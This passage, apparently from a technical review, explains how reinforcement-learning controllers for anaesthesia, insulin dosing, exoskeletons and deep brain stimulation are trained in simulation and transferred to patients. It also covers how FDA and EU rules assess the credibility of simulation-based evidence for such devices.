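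Success rates do not show where a model goes wrong. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, instead compare a model's prediction for the next step, $f(x,u)$, with the observed result, $\hat f(x,u)$, for each state $x$ and action $u$. They train a neural network to give an upper limit $g$ on the error in each component $i$ of the state:

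$$\left| \hat f_i(x,u) - f_i(x,u) \right| \le g_i(x,u)$$

A controller can then allow for larger errors where the model is less reliable. The method adds a margin for states and actions between the sampled points, based on how quickly the error can change. Sangeerth and Jagtap tested it on a wheeled robot and a pendulum, with a detailed simulator in place of the real system. The method needs samples from the whole range of states and actions, which a researcher could not safely collect from a patient. Researchers can still compare predictions with measurements in the states a patient passes through during treatment, as Moore and colleagues did every five seconds.

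Another approach is to introduce differences on purpose. Lavoe, Yao and Mohanty did this in *Sim2Signal* (2026) with simulated traffic lights, changing observation, action, dynamics or reward one at a time. They tested 18 methods for reducing the loss of performance. A method that helped in one case could fail in another, except when the difference was in the actions. Developers of medical controllers could add a delay or a sensor error to a patient model and see how much performance falls. But they can only test the differences they think of, and some are unexpected, as when Moore and colleagues' volunteers fell asleep.

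### When feedback corrects a difference and when it makes it worse

A closed-loop controller does not need an exact model, because it can respond to the effects of its own errors. If a patient is unusually sensitive to propofol, the BIS falls below the target and the controller gives less. In most of the volunteers' sessions at a target of 40, the measured BIS differed markedly from the model's prediction, but the controller generally kept it near the target without changing its policy. Prediction error alone is therefore not a reliable measure of how well a controller will perform.

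Delay makes this kind of correction much less reliable. Consider a simple controller that, according to its model, removes half of the measured error at each step. If the real patient is $k$ times as sensitive as the model and each measurement is $d$ steps old, the error $e$ follows

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.5\,k\,e_{t-d}$$

With no delay, the error shrinks to zero for any $k$ below 4, so even a patient three times as sensitive as the model eventually settles at the target. The limit falls to 2 with a delay of one step and to about 1.24 with a delay of two. With the two-step delay, a patient just 25% more sensitive than the model would swing further and further above and below the target, because the controller keeps correcting an error that its earlier doses have already removed.

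Moore and colleagues attribute the oscillation in their pilot studies to this problem, since smoothing the noisy readings added to the drug's own delay.

Researchers have studied feedback control of muscle relaxants, which anaesthetists use to keep patients still. In *Design of Cycles by Impulsive Feedback* (2025), a controller designed for the average patient performed acceptably on a set of models fitted to clinical data. But *Nonlinear dynamics in pulse-modulated feedback drug dosing* (2025) shows through mathematical analysis and simulation that using continuous measurements to control separate doses can produce complex, irregular behaviour. A developer therefore has to check a controller's stability across the range of likely patients as well as its average performance.

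Feedback cannot correct a measurement error. If muscle activity makes the BIS read 10 points too high, the controller gives more propofol until the reading reaches the target, which leaves the patient 10 points too deep. Moore and colleagues simulated resistance to propofol by adding a constant to the BIS. A faulty sensor that read too high by the same amount would give the controller the same numbers, but only the resistant patient needs the extra drug. Telling the two cases apart takes another source of information, such as blood pressure or an anaesthetist's judgment.

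Because a propofol controller cannot remove the drug, it can deepen anaesthesia faster than it can lighten it. Volunteers took an average of 5.2 minutes to settle when the target moved from 60 to 40, and 8.4 minutes in the opposite direction, even excluding those who fell naturally asleep. An unexpectedly sensitive patient may therefore spend longer away from the target than an unexpectedly resistant one.

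A mistake can also put a system in a state that training did not prepare the policy for, where its next action is likely to be worse. In the experiments by Fischer and colleagues, the policy never recovered on its own after steering the wire into a wrong branch. Clinicians who could switch the policy on and off succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 95% when they steered the robot without it, so the recovery came mainly from the clinicians.

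## Training for varied patients and adjusting to one

A developer can prepare for differences between patients by training a policy that tolerates them or by making the simulated patient more like the real one. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) divides the methods for walking robots in much the same way, and adds a third group that adapts the policy once the robot is in use.

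A simplified insulin problem shows how the methods differ. Suppose a patient's blood glucose is 240 milligrams per decilitre and the target is 120. One unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 in a resistant patient, 40 in a typical one and 60 in a sensitive one, so they need 4, 3 and 2 units. The penalty is the distance between final glucose and the target, and it is doubled if glucose ends below the target because low glucose is the more immediate danger. The table shows each patient's final glucose if the controller gives one dose and takes no further readings.

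| Training | Dose (units) | Resistant | Typical | Sensitive | Average penalty | Worst penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the typical patient only | 3 | 150 | 120 | 60 | 50 | 120 |
| On all three, for the best average | 2 | 180 | 160 | 120 | 33 | 60 |
| On all three, for the best worst case | 2.4 | 168 | 144 | 96 | 40 | 48 |
| On a model fitted to each patient | 4, 3 or 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

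Training on the typical patient alone gives that patient a perfect result and leaves the sensitive one with dangerously low glucose.

### Training on a range of patients

Domain randomisation varies the model's parameters during training. At the start of each simulated episode, the program draws a new set of parameter values $\mu$, such as insulin sensitivity and speed of digestion, from a distribution $\rho$ that the developer has chosen. The policy treats that virtual patient, the learner updates the policy, and the next episode begins with a new draw. If $J(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ in a patient with parameters $\mu$, training looks for

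$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\left[J(\pi,\mu)\right]$$

This method needs no data from the patient who will receive the treatment, although the developer needs data from other people to choose a sensible range. Some patients do worse than they would under a more specific policy. In the example, the typical patient ends at 160 instead of 120, because a larger dose would endanger the sensitive patient. A wider range usually increases this gap, but a narrow one leaves out some of the people the controller will treat.

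A controller can dose varied patients better if it remembers how each one responded to earlier insulin. If it gives one unit first and waits, glucose falls by 30, 40 or 60 depending on the patient, and the size of the fall shows how much more insulin to give. A policy that receives its recent readings and doses as inputs can learn this strategy during randomised training, and can then adjust to a patient without any change to the policy itself. Real insulin takes hours to act, though, and a meal in the meantime makes the result hard to interpret.

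### Training for the worst case

Because domain randomisation maximises an average, a policy can score well while doing badly in a few unusual patients. Worst-case training, often called robust training, maximises the return in whichever patient does worst:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu\in U}\; J(\pi,\mu)$$

Here $U$ is the set of parameter values that the developer considers possible. Training usually alternates between searching $U$ for the virtual patient in whom the current policy performs worst and improving the policy on that patient. This training needs no data from the person being treated, and the developer has to decide which patients are possible but doesn't have to estimate how common each type is.

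In the example, worst-case training lowers the largest penalty from 60 to 48 but raises the average from 33 to 40. The resistant patient had the largest penalty under average-case training, so worst-case training raises the insulin dose for everyone, and the sensitive patient's glucose drops to 96. Whether a robust policy is cautious depends on how heavily the reward penalises low glucose compared with high glucose, and on which extreme patients are in $U$. A single virtual patient with unrealistic parameters can determine everyone's dose. One compromise is to maximise the average reward over the worst 10% of patients, which makes the policy less dependent on any one of them.

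### Fitting the model to one patient first

If the developer has records from the patient, the model's parameters can come from those records. The first step is to find the values whose predicted glucose $\hat g_t$ best matches the measured glucose $g_t$, and the second is to train on the fitted model:

$$\hat\mu = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_t \left(g_t - \hat g_t(\mu)\right)^2, \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi,\hat\mu)$$

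This requires a record of glucose, insulin doses and meals that is long and varied enough to separate their effects. With a perfect fit, average performance does not drop, as in the last row of the table. Wang and colleagues' individually trained sepsis policies also beat their population policies, but the test favoured the individual policies.

Fitting the model badly to a patient can be worse than not fitting it at all. Suppose the sensitive patient takes the correct 2 units but also eats an unrecorded snack that raises glucose by 40. Glucose falls by only 80, so the fitted model has a sensitivity of 40 per unit. It matches the record perfectly but mistakes the snack's effect for lower insulin sensitivity. The policy therefore gives 3 units next time, and without a snack, glucose falls to 60. It is safer to find all the parameter values reasonably consistent with the record and randomise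 over those. This range is narrower than the range for the whole population, and it shrinks as good data accumulate.

### Starting from a population policy

A developer can also train on many virtual patients and continue training on one. If $w$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's neural network, pretraining finds the values $w_0$ with the best average return across the population. Fine-tuning starts at $w_0$ and changes $w$ in small steps that increase the return for one patient:

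$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \nabla_w J(\pi_w, \mu_{\text{patient}})$$

Treatment starts with the population policy and its loss of performance, which fine-tuning gradually reduces. Fine-tuning needs data showing how this patient responds to different doses. Those data must come from suitable past records of the patient or from new treatment decisions, which bring back the risks of exploration.

In an early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox and colleagues (2020) tested RL on the 30 virtual patients of the open-source UVA/Padova simulator. Over 2.1 million simulated hours, RL reduced median glycaemic risk, a score that penalises both high and low glucose, from 8.34 with conventional control to 4.24, and total time with low glucose from 4,610 days to 6. The learned policies could also adapt to a new virtual patient with little additional data. A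 learned insulin policy has since been tested in a small trial in people.

Later work tried to reduce the amount of trial and error. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control in People with Type 1 Diabetes*, Emerson, Guy and McConville (2023) tested offline RL, which learns from existing records, on the same 30 virtual patients. Their best method kept glucose in the healthy range 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest existing controller, without more low-glucose events. It used less than a tenth of the samples that ordinary RL needed for stable performance. But the records came from the simulator used for the test, so the result does not show how the method would perform with a real patient's incomplete diary of meals and doses.

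### Starting from a similar patient

A population average may be a poor starting point for someone far from average. In 2023, Noaro and colleagues built a calculator for mealtime insulin doses by sorting virtual patients into eight clusters and training a policy for a representative of each. For each new patient, they started from the matching policy and personalised it.

Their calculator uses double deep Q-learning. Like TD3, this method guards against overestimated values, but it does so by choosing the next action with one network and valuing it with another, $Q^-$:

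$$y = r + \gamma\, Q^{-}\!\left(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

In a 60-day simulation, the calculator roughly halved the time with low glucose, from 8.78% with the standard dosing formula to 4.17%. Time in the target range rose only slightly, from 68.35% to 70.08%.

Basu, Kondrup and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, transfer a model of the patient's glucose instead of a policy. They first measure how each virtual patient responds to the smallest insulin dose $i$, starting at 100 milligrams per decilitre with no food or other insulin in the body. Glucose eventually rises, and the speed of the rise gives an index of sensitivity:

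$$\kappa = \frac{120 - 100}{i \times (\text{time taken to reach } 120)}$$

A low $\kappa$ means the dose held glucose down for longer. Virtual patients with similar $\kappa$ values form a group, and a neural network trained on 10,000 simulated treatment records from one member learns to predict glucose. That network serves as the initial model of a new patient in the same group, who is also simulated. During treatment, the controller learns from the new patient's responses and from 45-minute continuations that the network predicts. The new patient's data also update the network.

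Transferring a model worked better when both patients were in the same group. A model from adult 3 helped the controller learn to treat adult 6, who was in the same group, but was of little use for adult 8, who was in a different one. Learning improved when Basu and colleagues switched to a model from adult 2, who was in adult 8's group. Transferred models did consistently worse without fine-tuning. Copying the reference patient's finished policy worked well at first, but policies that learned from the new patient eventually did better. When the patients are poorly matched, Basu and colleagues recommend learning from the new patient's data alone.

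The researchers compared the fine-tuned method with standard treatment, which combines a steady background dose of insulin with extra insulin at meals. The target glucose range was 100 to 150, and an episode ended if glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200.

| Virtual patient | Hours until glucose left 70–200: standard / learned | Share of that time in target: standard / learned |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3.5 / 6.8 | 50% / 52% |
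| Adolescent | 3.1 / 5.8 | 43% / 46% |
| Child | 2.9 / 6.8 | 47% / 51% |

The learned policies kept glucose out of the dangerous ranges for about twice as long as the standard treatment did, but during that time glucose was in the target range only slightly more often. The comparison also favours the learned policies, because the standard treatment used the reference patient's dose settings instead of the treated patient's own. Their advantage is more credible because a conventional feedback controller that Basu and colleagues did tune to each treated patient performed no better than the standard treatment. Even so, keeping glucose in a safe range for an average of less than seven hours would be poor control in a real person.

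Basu and colleagues also trained a glucose model on one virtual adult and used it to predict one real person's readings five minutes ahead. In 91.31% of 1,911 samples, the prediction fell in the correct zone (low, on target or high). This accuracy measures prediction, not treatment, because no learned policy chose a dose for this person. They removed readings outside 70 to 200 and ignored the person's mealtime doses. Glucose changes little in five minutes, so a forecast that repeated the last reading might also have scored well.

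Matching a real patient would also be harder than matching a virtual one. The sensitivity test requires that the patient have no food or other active insulin in their body. A simulator can create these conditions immediately, but someone with type 1 diabetes would have to fast and stop their background insulin.

### An exoskeleton controller worn by people

The insulin policies above were tested only in simulation, so their results don't show whether training for varied patients works in practice. Powered exoskeletons, which help the wearer walk, provide a test on people. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a hip exoskeleton's controller entirely on a simulated person with 208 muscles. The simulated person learned to walk, run and climb stairs from ten seconds of recorded movement per activity, all from one individual,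 while the controller learned to reduce the muscles' effort.

In each episode, the program randomised the strength of the leg muscles and properties of the exoskeleton such as its mass, friction and sensor delay. The controller received only the angle and speed of each thigh, which wearable sensors can measure, but its reward used muscle activity that only the simulation could supply. Training took just under eight hours on one graphics processor.

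The researchers then put the exoskeleton on healthy volunteers, eight for each activity, without adjusting the policy to any of them. Compared with wearing no device, the volunteers used an average of 24.3% less energy walking, 13.1% less running and 15.4% less climbing stairs. The experiments did not include a controller trained without randomisation, so they do not show how much randomisation contributed.

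Ten other researchers, including Collins and De Groote, dispute these results in the preprint *Experiment-free learning of exoskeleton assistance remains an unsolved problem*. They argue that the savings exceed what is physiologically possible for the mechanical power the device delivered. They also object that nobody can check the algorithm, because the original team released pseudocode instead of runnable code.

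Two later studies, which share a co-author with the disputed one, support the general approach but found smaller savings. In *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026), Yuan, Wolf and colleagues trained a controller on a simpler simulated body with 26 muscles, without randomising it. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026), the same group used a body with 304 muscle units and randomised its size, strength, gait and walking speed. Eight healthy adults each tried both controllers in one session.

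| Energy saved while walking | Without randomisation | With randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average, compared with the device switched off | 19.7% | 18.3% |
| Range across individuals | 15.4% to 25.5% | 7.2% to 27.7% |
| Average, compared with no device | 9.1% | 7.4% (not significant) |

Savings varied more from person to person with the randomised controller here, although randomisation should make a controller more consistent, and two people used more energy with it than with no device. This is only weak evidence against randomisation, because the controllers also differed in their rewards and training schedules, and both often reached the same limit on torque, or turning force, which may have hidden differences between them. The smaller savings don't settle the dispute over the 2024 results either, because this exoskeleton weighed almost twice as much and gave less assistance. Yuan and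 colleagues also cite a saving of 15.2% over walking without a device for another simulation-trained hip controller.

All of these figures come from healthy people. Luo, Jiang and colleagues say their controller is not directly suitable for people with impaired walking. A team member said in the University of Michigan's *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons* that early tests had begun in older adults and people with conditions such as cerebral palsy. According to *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026), studies of simulation-trained controllers on real people have involved healthy participants, while studies of impaired walking have relied on simulated patients.

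### What randomisation cannot supply

Yuan and colleagues allowed up to 18 newton metres of torque in the simulation but only 12 on people. Their simulation fixed the exoskeleton almost rigidly to the body, whereas a real one can wobble and slip at higher torque. Randomising the wearer's body and gait did not reproduce this movement. Luo, Jiang and colleagues had instead modelled the straps as springs and dampers, which let the simulated device move against the body.

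Randomisation varies the parameter values in a model's equations but not the equations themselves. If no set of values reproduces the patient's real behaviour, drawing more virtual patients or widening the range of values cannot add that behaviour to the training.

In insulin dosing, for example, the *DTR-Bench* equations leave out exercise. Working muscles take up more glucose, and the body can remain more sensitive to insulin for hours afterwards, so exercise in the afternoon can cause low glucose at night. A developer can randomise insulin sensitivity, even within a single day, and the policy may learn to dose cautiously whenever glucose falls unexpectedly. But it cannot learn that exercise predicts a fall several hours later, because the simulated patients never exercise. Adding heart rate as an input would not help, because heart rate would have no connection with glucose in a simulator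 without exercise.

The developer can add the mechanism to the equations, learn it from patient data, or stop the controller in situations the model does not cover. Luo, Jiang and colleagues' device, for example, stops assisting if the wearer's range of hip movement differs by more than 50% from the movements used in training.

### Learning the missing part from the patient

For brain stimulation, the least certain part of the model is often the effect of the stimulation. In *Coprocessor Actor Critic*, Pan, Schrum and colleagues (2024) propose learning this effect from the patient and everything else in simulation. Their method is intended for stroke patients who know where they want to move an arm or hand but cannot produce the movement properly. An implant would stimulate the motor cortex to help them.

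In the first stage, a simulator of muscles and joints is used to learn $Q(s,a)$, the value of making movement $a$ when the body is in position $s$. This stage needs no data from the patient. In the second stage, a neural network $\hat F(s,u)$ learns which movement follows from stimulation $u$. At each step, the controller chooses the stimulation whose predicted movement has the highest value:

$$u^* = \arg\max_{u}\; Q\!\left(s,\, \hat F(s,u)\right)$$

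It then observes the actual movement and corrects $\hat F$. An injured brain may be unable to produce some of the movements that $Q$ rates highly, so the program also keeps revising $Q$ to count only the future movements that stimulation can bring about:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q\!\left(s',\, \hat F(s',u')\right)$$

Pan and colleagues allowed only 25 practice episodes, because they thought more repetitions would exhaust a stroke patient. They tested the method on a simulated brain, an artificial neural network whose activity resembles recordings from monkeys, and disabled between 0% and 100% of its motor cortex. The method learned useful stimulation within the 25 episodes. SAC, which had to learn everything by trial and error, often improved little in that time. When it did catch up, it typically needed at least twice as many episodes. The advantage was largest in a task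 that required precise finger positions. In a simpler reaching task, an existing method that learns a model of the whole problem did about as well.

The new method also performed better during learning, since it tried stimulation that was predicted to help instead of choosing at random. This matters as much to a patient as the final result, because the patient is also being treated during the practice episodes.

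But Pan and colleagues used the same simulated body to learn the value of movements and to test the controller, so that part of the experiment avoided one of the main difficulties, a mismatch between training and testing. They also assumed that the best movement for a task is the same in every patient, which may not be true for someone whose muscles are weak or stiff after a stroke. A real system would need sensors for muscle activity and body position, and the method does not guarantee that the stimulation it tries will be safe.

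Pan and colleagues left tests in patients for future work, and planned to have clinicians restrict the range of stimulation. For Parkinson's disease, other researchers have instead applied offline RL to recordings from patients who already have a DBS implant.

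## What evidence regulators ask for

In the United States, before testing a learned controller that could seriously harm participants, a developer needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA and approval from an ethics board. The developer reports earlier laboratory, animal and human tests in the application, and the FDA weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits and the knowledge the trial would produce. The FDA requires stronger evidence before the device can be sold, enough to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective for its intended patients.

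Two FDA guidance documents matter most for controllers developed in simulation. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) explains how to justify trust in a model. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers the controller and the equipment around it. Both contain recommendations, which a company may meet in another way. The FDA still listed both documents as final in early 2026.

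### Verification, validation and uncertainty

*Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (2019), by Parvinian, Pathmanathan and their FDA colleagues, reviews the models behind closed-loop devices for intensive care and anaesthesia. It defines verification as checking that the computer solves the model's equations correctly, and validation as checking that the equations describe the real world well enough.

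Developers can verify a simulation without involving patients. A simulation moves forward in small time steps, which introduces errors, so a developer can halve the step and see whether the results change. The developer also looks for programming mistakes. A model can pass these checks and still represent the patient inaccurately.

Validation compares the model's predictions with real measurements, preferably ones the developer did not use to build the model. Calibration adjusts a model until it matches a set of data, so a good match to that same data is weaker evidence. In one anaesthesia study that Parvinian and colleagues reviewed, the model followed a patient's readings during the stretches used to fit it but apparently not outside them.

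Uncertainty quantification shows how much a model's predictions could vary because its inputs are uncertain. The developer gives each uncertain input a range of values and their probabilities, runs the model many times with values drawn at random, and reports the spread of results. For propofol, one such input is how quickly the drug reaches the brain. But this method covers only the uncertainties the developer includes, so it would not have shown Moore and colleagues that their volunteers might fall asleep.

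### Matching the evidence to the risk

How much checking a model needs depends on what the developer plans to use it for. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard, V&V 40, sets out a procedure for deciding how much is enough, and the FDA based its own guidance on that standard.

The developer first states a question about the device or patient, then the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering that question. The developer then assesses model risk, which combines the model's influence (how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision (how severe the harm could be and how likely it is). The greater the model risk, the more rigorous the evidence should be.

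Parvinian and colleagues give two examples. In the first, developers use a model to design a controller. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs the design, but the consequence of a mistake is low because further simulations and animal studies will follow before anyone uses the controller on a patient. The overall risk is therefore medium. In the second, developers use a model to check that a finished controller is stable before a clinical study. The model's influence is again high, but a mistake could now injure someone, so the overall risk is high. A model can therefore be good enough to train a policy but not good enough to justify trying that policy in people.

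The FDA also generally expects developers to evaluate a controller on a different model from the one they used to design it. The evaluation model may need to include a wider range of bodily responses and disturbances. Many learned policies for insulin, sepsis and brain stimulation would not meet this expectation because their developers trained and tested them on the same simulator.

V&V 40 divides the evidence into 13 credibility factors. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* gives the number as 23, which is the total when each subdivision is counted separately. For each factor, the developer defines levels of rigour and chooses one to suit the risk. In a webinar on the FDA's guidance, Pathmanathan (2024) used the number of test samples as an example. The lowest level is a single sample, the next is several samples but too few for statistics, and the highest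 is a statistically meaningful number.

The standard was written with laboratory bench tests in mind, and a bench test cannot show how a brain responds to stimulation. The FDA therefore recognises eight kinds of evidence, including comparisons with animals, individual patients and the range of results in a population. Developers can show the agency their plan before they collect the data. They must then argue that the evidence is adequate, because no formula determines whether it is. FDA scientist Brent Craven acknowledged in the agency's webinar (2024) that this judgment is sometimes subjective.

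According to the FDA's summary (2023), the guidance applies to models built from physical or biological principles and excludes machine learning, which leaves an important gap for learned controllers. It covers the Parkinson's network and the propofol equations, but not a simulator learned entirely from hospital records. For a hybrid, such as Wang and colleagues' sepsis simulator, the FDA suggests assessing the hand-written equations and the learned part separately as far as possible. This is difficult when the learned part exists to correct the equations.

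The policy is also a product of machine learning. The FDA recommends in its closed-loop guidance that developers describe how they trained and tested such a controller and explain why their data represent the intended patients. But the agency gives no specific advice on machine learning in these devices and tells companies to discuss their plans with it. A company with an RL controller must therefore negotiate some of the most important requirements case by case.

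### An imagined DBS controller

Suppose a company has trained a policy to adjust DBS amplitude using beta power recorded by the same lead. The policy is frozen, and a clinician sets upper and lower amplitude limits for each patient. The company wants to test it in a clinic on ten people for two hours each. The figures below are invented, since the developer has to propose and defend its own.

| Step | The company's answer |
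|---|---|
| Question | Could the amplitude keep swinging between its limits in any likely participant during the two hours? |
| Context of use | Run the policy on 500 virtual patients, with sensor noise, delays and medication wearing off. Do no animal tests. |
| Model influence | High, because no other evidence answers the question |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Medium: returning stiffness or involuntary movements, with staff present and only amplitudes the patient has already tolerated |
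| Model risk | Medium to high |
| Comparison data | Recordings from 20 other patients while clinicians raise and lower the amplitude, including as medication wears off |
| Acceptance threshold | Predicted changes in beta power within 20% of the measured changes, and no continued swinging at up to 1.2 times the highest sensitivity measured |

Pathmanathan advises asking a narrow question rather than simply whether a device is safe. For example, a simulation can test whether feedback causes the amplitude to swing, provided that it models the delays and the patient's response with reasonable accuracy.

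Sensitivity here means the change in beta power per milliampere, relative to that of a typical virtual patient. Suppose the 20 patients' sensitivities range from 0.6 to 1.3. Allowing for a 20% prediction error, the company must test the policy up to 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56. If swinging begins only at 1.8, the policy passes. If the model's errors were as large as 50%, the highest plausible sensitivity would be 1.95 and the policy would fail. The company would then have to improve the model or make the policy react more gently. It should set the threshold before seeing the results so that it can't choose one the policy happens to meet.

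The weakness is that the company measured too few real patients. If the ten participants come from the same population as the 20 in the comparison group, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one participant is more sensitive than all 20, and so outside the range the company measured. Simulating 5,000 virtual patients instead of 500 would not change this. The gap between 1.56 and 1.8 gives some protection, but the company would need to measure more real patients to find out whether it is wide enough.

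The company could lower the model's influence by adding animal tests, or reduce the possible harm by narrowing the amplitude limits. Sending participants home with the controller for three months would raise the risk and require new evidence, because two hours of recordings cannot show how the controller performs during sleep or illness, or when the beta peak drifts.

The network that Carter, Gao and their colleagues used would not suit this purpose as it stands, because it does not include medication and the validation that Gao and colleagues cite comes from rats. The company would have to explain why a rat's response predicts a person's, or collect human data.

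### Sensor failure, lost communication and human override

The FDA wants developers to consider hazards from the patient, the equipment and the people using it, because even a good patient model is of little help if a sensor comes loose. Its closed-loop guidance covers devices such as anaesthesia machines, ventilators and insulin systems. Parts of the guidance also apply to implanted brain stimulators, but the FDA notes that their long-term use may raise issues the guidance does not address.

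Developers should establish how closely the sensor's reading follows the bodily quantity they want to control, including in patients who take other drugs or move around. A sensor accurate enough for a monitor may not be accurate enough for a controller that acts on every reading. The controller also needs a planned response to noisy or missing data. Where necessary, the device should detect a faulty or drifting sensor and switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode.

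Communication can fail between any two parts of the system, and even a delay can make the treatment unstable. The pump or stimulator may also deliver something other than what the controller specified. To find such faults, developers can connect the real hardware to a simulated patient. The simulated patient sends signals to the sensor, and the controller responds. The test equipment then measures what the pump or stimulator delivers and feeds the measurement back into the simulation. The test equipment can add delays, so developers have to measure those too.

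In one of the FDA's examples, when a sensor disconnects, the device alerts the user and continues giving the drug at a preset level. The best fallback depends on the treatment. For DBS, the patient's previous constant setting is an obvious choice. A constant dose of propofol is riskier, because a dose that suits a patient during a painful part of an operation may be too high a few minutes later.

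The fallback must not prevent a person from taking over. Developers should consider how long someone needs to notice the problem, understand it and respond, and they should test whether users can do it. If a clinician gives a drug by hand during the interruption, the device should require the dose to be entered before it resumes automatic control. Otherwise it would apply its limit on the total dose to the wrong amount. The FDA suggests that this total should include any drug the body has not yet responded to.

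A closed loop can also hide that a patient is getting worse. A controller might keep blood pressure normal by steadily increasing a drug, so the blood pressure alarm never sounds. The FDA recommends displaying how much treatment the device has given and warning the user when the device stays at its maximum for longer than expected. It also suggests that trainees practise with failed automation and missed alerts, because people who rarely need to intervene may trust the device too much and lose their skills.

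Human takeover is harder to arrange for a DBS controller used at home. No clinician is watching, the patient may be asleep, and the symptoms of a bad setting could make the patient's remote control hard to use. A fallback that works without a human response therefore matters more than the option for someone to take over.

### How the FDA came to accept simulated diabetes patients

In January 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing insulin controllers before human studies. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) argues that a small group of animals cannot represent the variety of people with type 1 diabetes, whereas a simulator can include hundreds of different patients and conditions too dangerous to test on anyone.

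Older diabetes simulators mostly predicted the average response of a population. The developers of the new one generated sets of parameter values covering the range seen in people with the disease. The simulator also reproduced the errors of three commercial glucose sensors and how two insulin pumps delivered doses.

The developers checked that the drop in glucose per unit of insulin varied about as much among the virtual patients as it does among real children and adults. They also used the virtual patients to reproduce glucose readings from children in a clinical study and from adults in experiments where researchers deliberately lowered their glucose to a moderate degree. Most DBS models have not been compared with people in this way.

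In April 2008, the FDA permitted a human trial of an insulin controller based on simulated tests alone. According to the University of Virginia, this cut development from several years to six months. The simulator runs a day of treatment in less than two seconds, according to the review *Diabetes Technology*, so researchers can test rare combinations of events. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists lost sensor data, large calibration errors, failed communication and unannounced meals among the problems that simulations can include.

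Calling the simulator "FDA-approved" can obscure the limits of the FDA's acceptance. Simulation was accepted as a replacement for animal trials, not human ones, and Kovatchev and colleagues stress that success in simulation does not guarantee success in people. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the acceptance as covering certain insulin treatments, so it does not extend to every diabetes drug or to simulators of other diseases.

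The accepted model also had known omissions. Its insulin sensitivity did not change during the day because the developers lacked the data to model this. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that the same meal therefore produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Versions up to 2013 had this problem, and a 2017 version corrected it. A controller trained only on an early version could not have learned to vary the dose for the same meal by time of day.

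The FDA's decision covered the use of the full simulator to test controllers, but many RL studies use the smaller open-source version. The decision also did not address whether a policy trained on these virtual patients for millions of hours is ready to be used on a real patient. Such a policy may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, and if so, further tests on the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

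### Software that changes after approval

The FDA usually has to review any change to an approved device that could affect its safety or effectiveness. A company that expects to retrain its device's software might therefore have to file a new submission for every update. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes future changes. The company can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

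The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for devices with AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- **The changes.** The company lists specific modifications that it can test, and the device must keep its original intended use.
- **The protocol.** The company explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
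- **The impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

A plan can, in principle, cover a controller that keeps adapting to a single patient. The guidance allows updates that differ from one device to another, including those based on an individual patient's characteristics, and updates that the software installs automatically. Testing each new version is difficult in practice, because one patient supplies little data and recordings made under the old policy do not directly show what would have happened under the new one.

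Periodic retraining fits the imagined DBS controller best. A plan might allow monthly retraining on at least two weeks of the patient's recordings, with the amplitude limits unchanged. The company would test each new policy on recordings held back from training and on the full set of virtual patients. A clinician would approve each update and could restore the old version.

A controller that revises its policy every few seconds leaves no time for such tests. The company would instead need evidence about every policy the controller could learn, such as a demonstration that none can exceed a tested amplitude or rate of change. This evidence is much harder to produce than a test result for one frozen policy, though tight limits on the device would make it easier.

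### The European Union's two sets of rules

In the EU, a DBS controller has to meet the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, and the AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for devices that use AI. The Medical Device Regulation puts active implants in its highest risk class, along with closed-loop treatment devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess these devices before they can be sold. Manufacturers of implants and other highest-risk devices generally have to run clinical investigations, with exceptions such as some modified versions of their own earlier products. Simulation can support an application, but it does not normally replace evidence from humans.

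The AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer must manage the quality of its training data, keep automatic logs, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. Much of this overlaps with the device rules, and the Act lets manufacturers combine the documentation and assessment. For systems that keep learning, the Act also requires protection against feedback loops in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. A similar problem arises when a DBS controller learns from brain signals that it has altered.

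The two laws treat later changes differently. Under the AI Act, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it, which resembles the American approach. But the 2017 device regulation has no equivalent of the FDA's change control plan, and the notified body must approve changes that could affect a high-risk device's safety or performance. The regulation also requires software to perform repeatably, which is easier to show for a frozen policy than for one that keeps changing. Meeting the AI Act's condition therefore does not by itself permit a company to update an implant.

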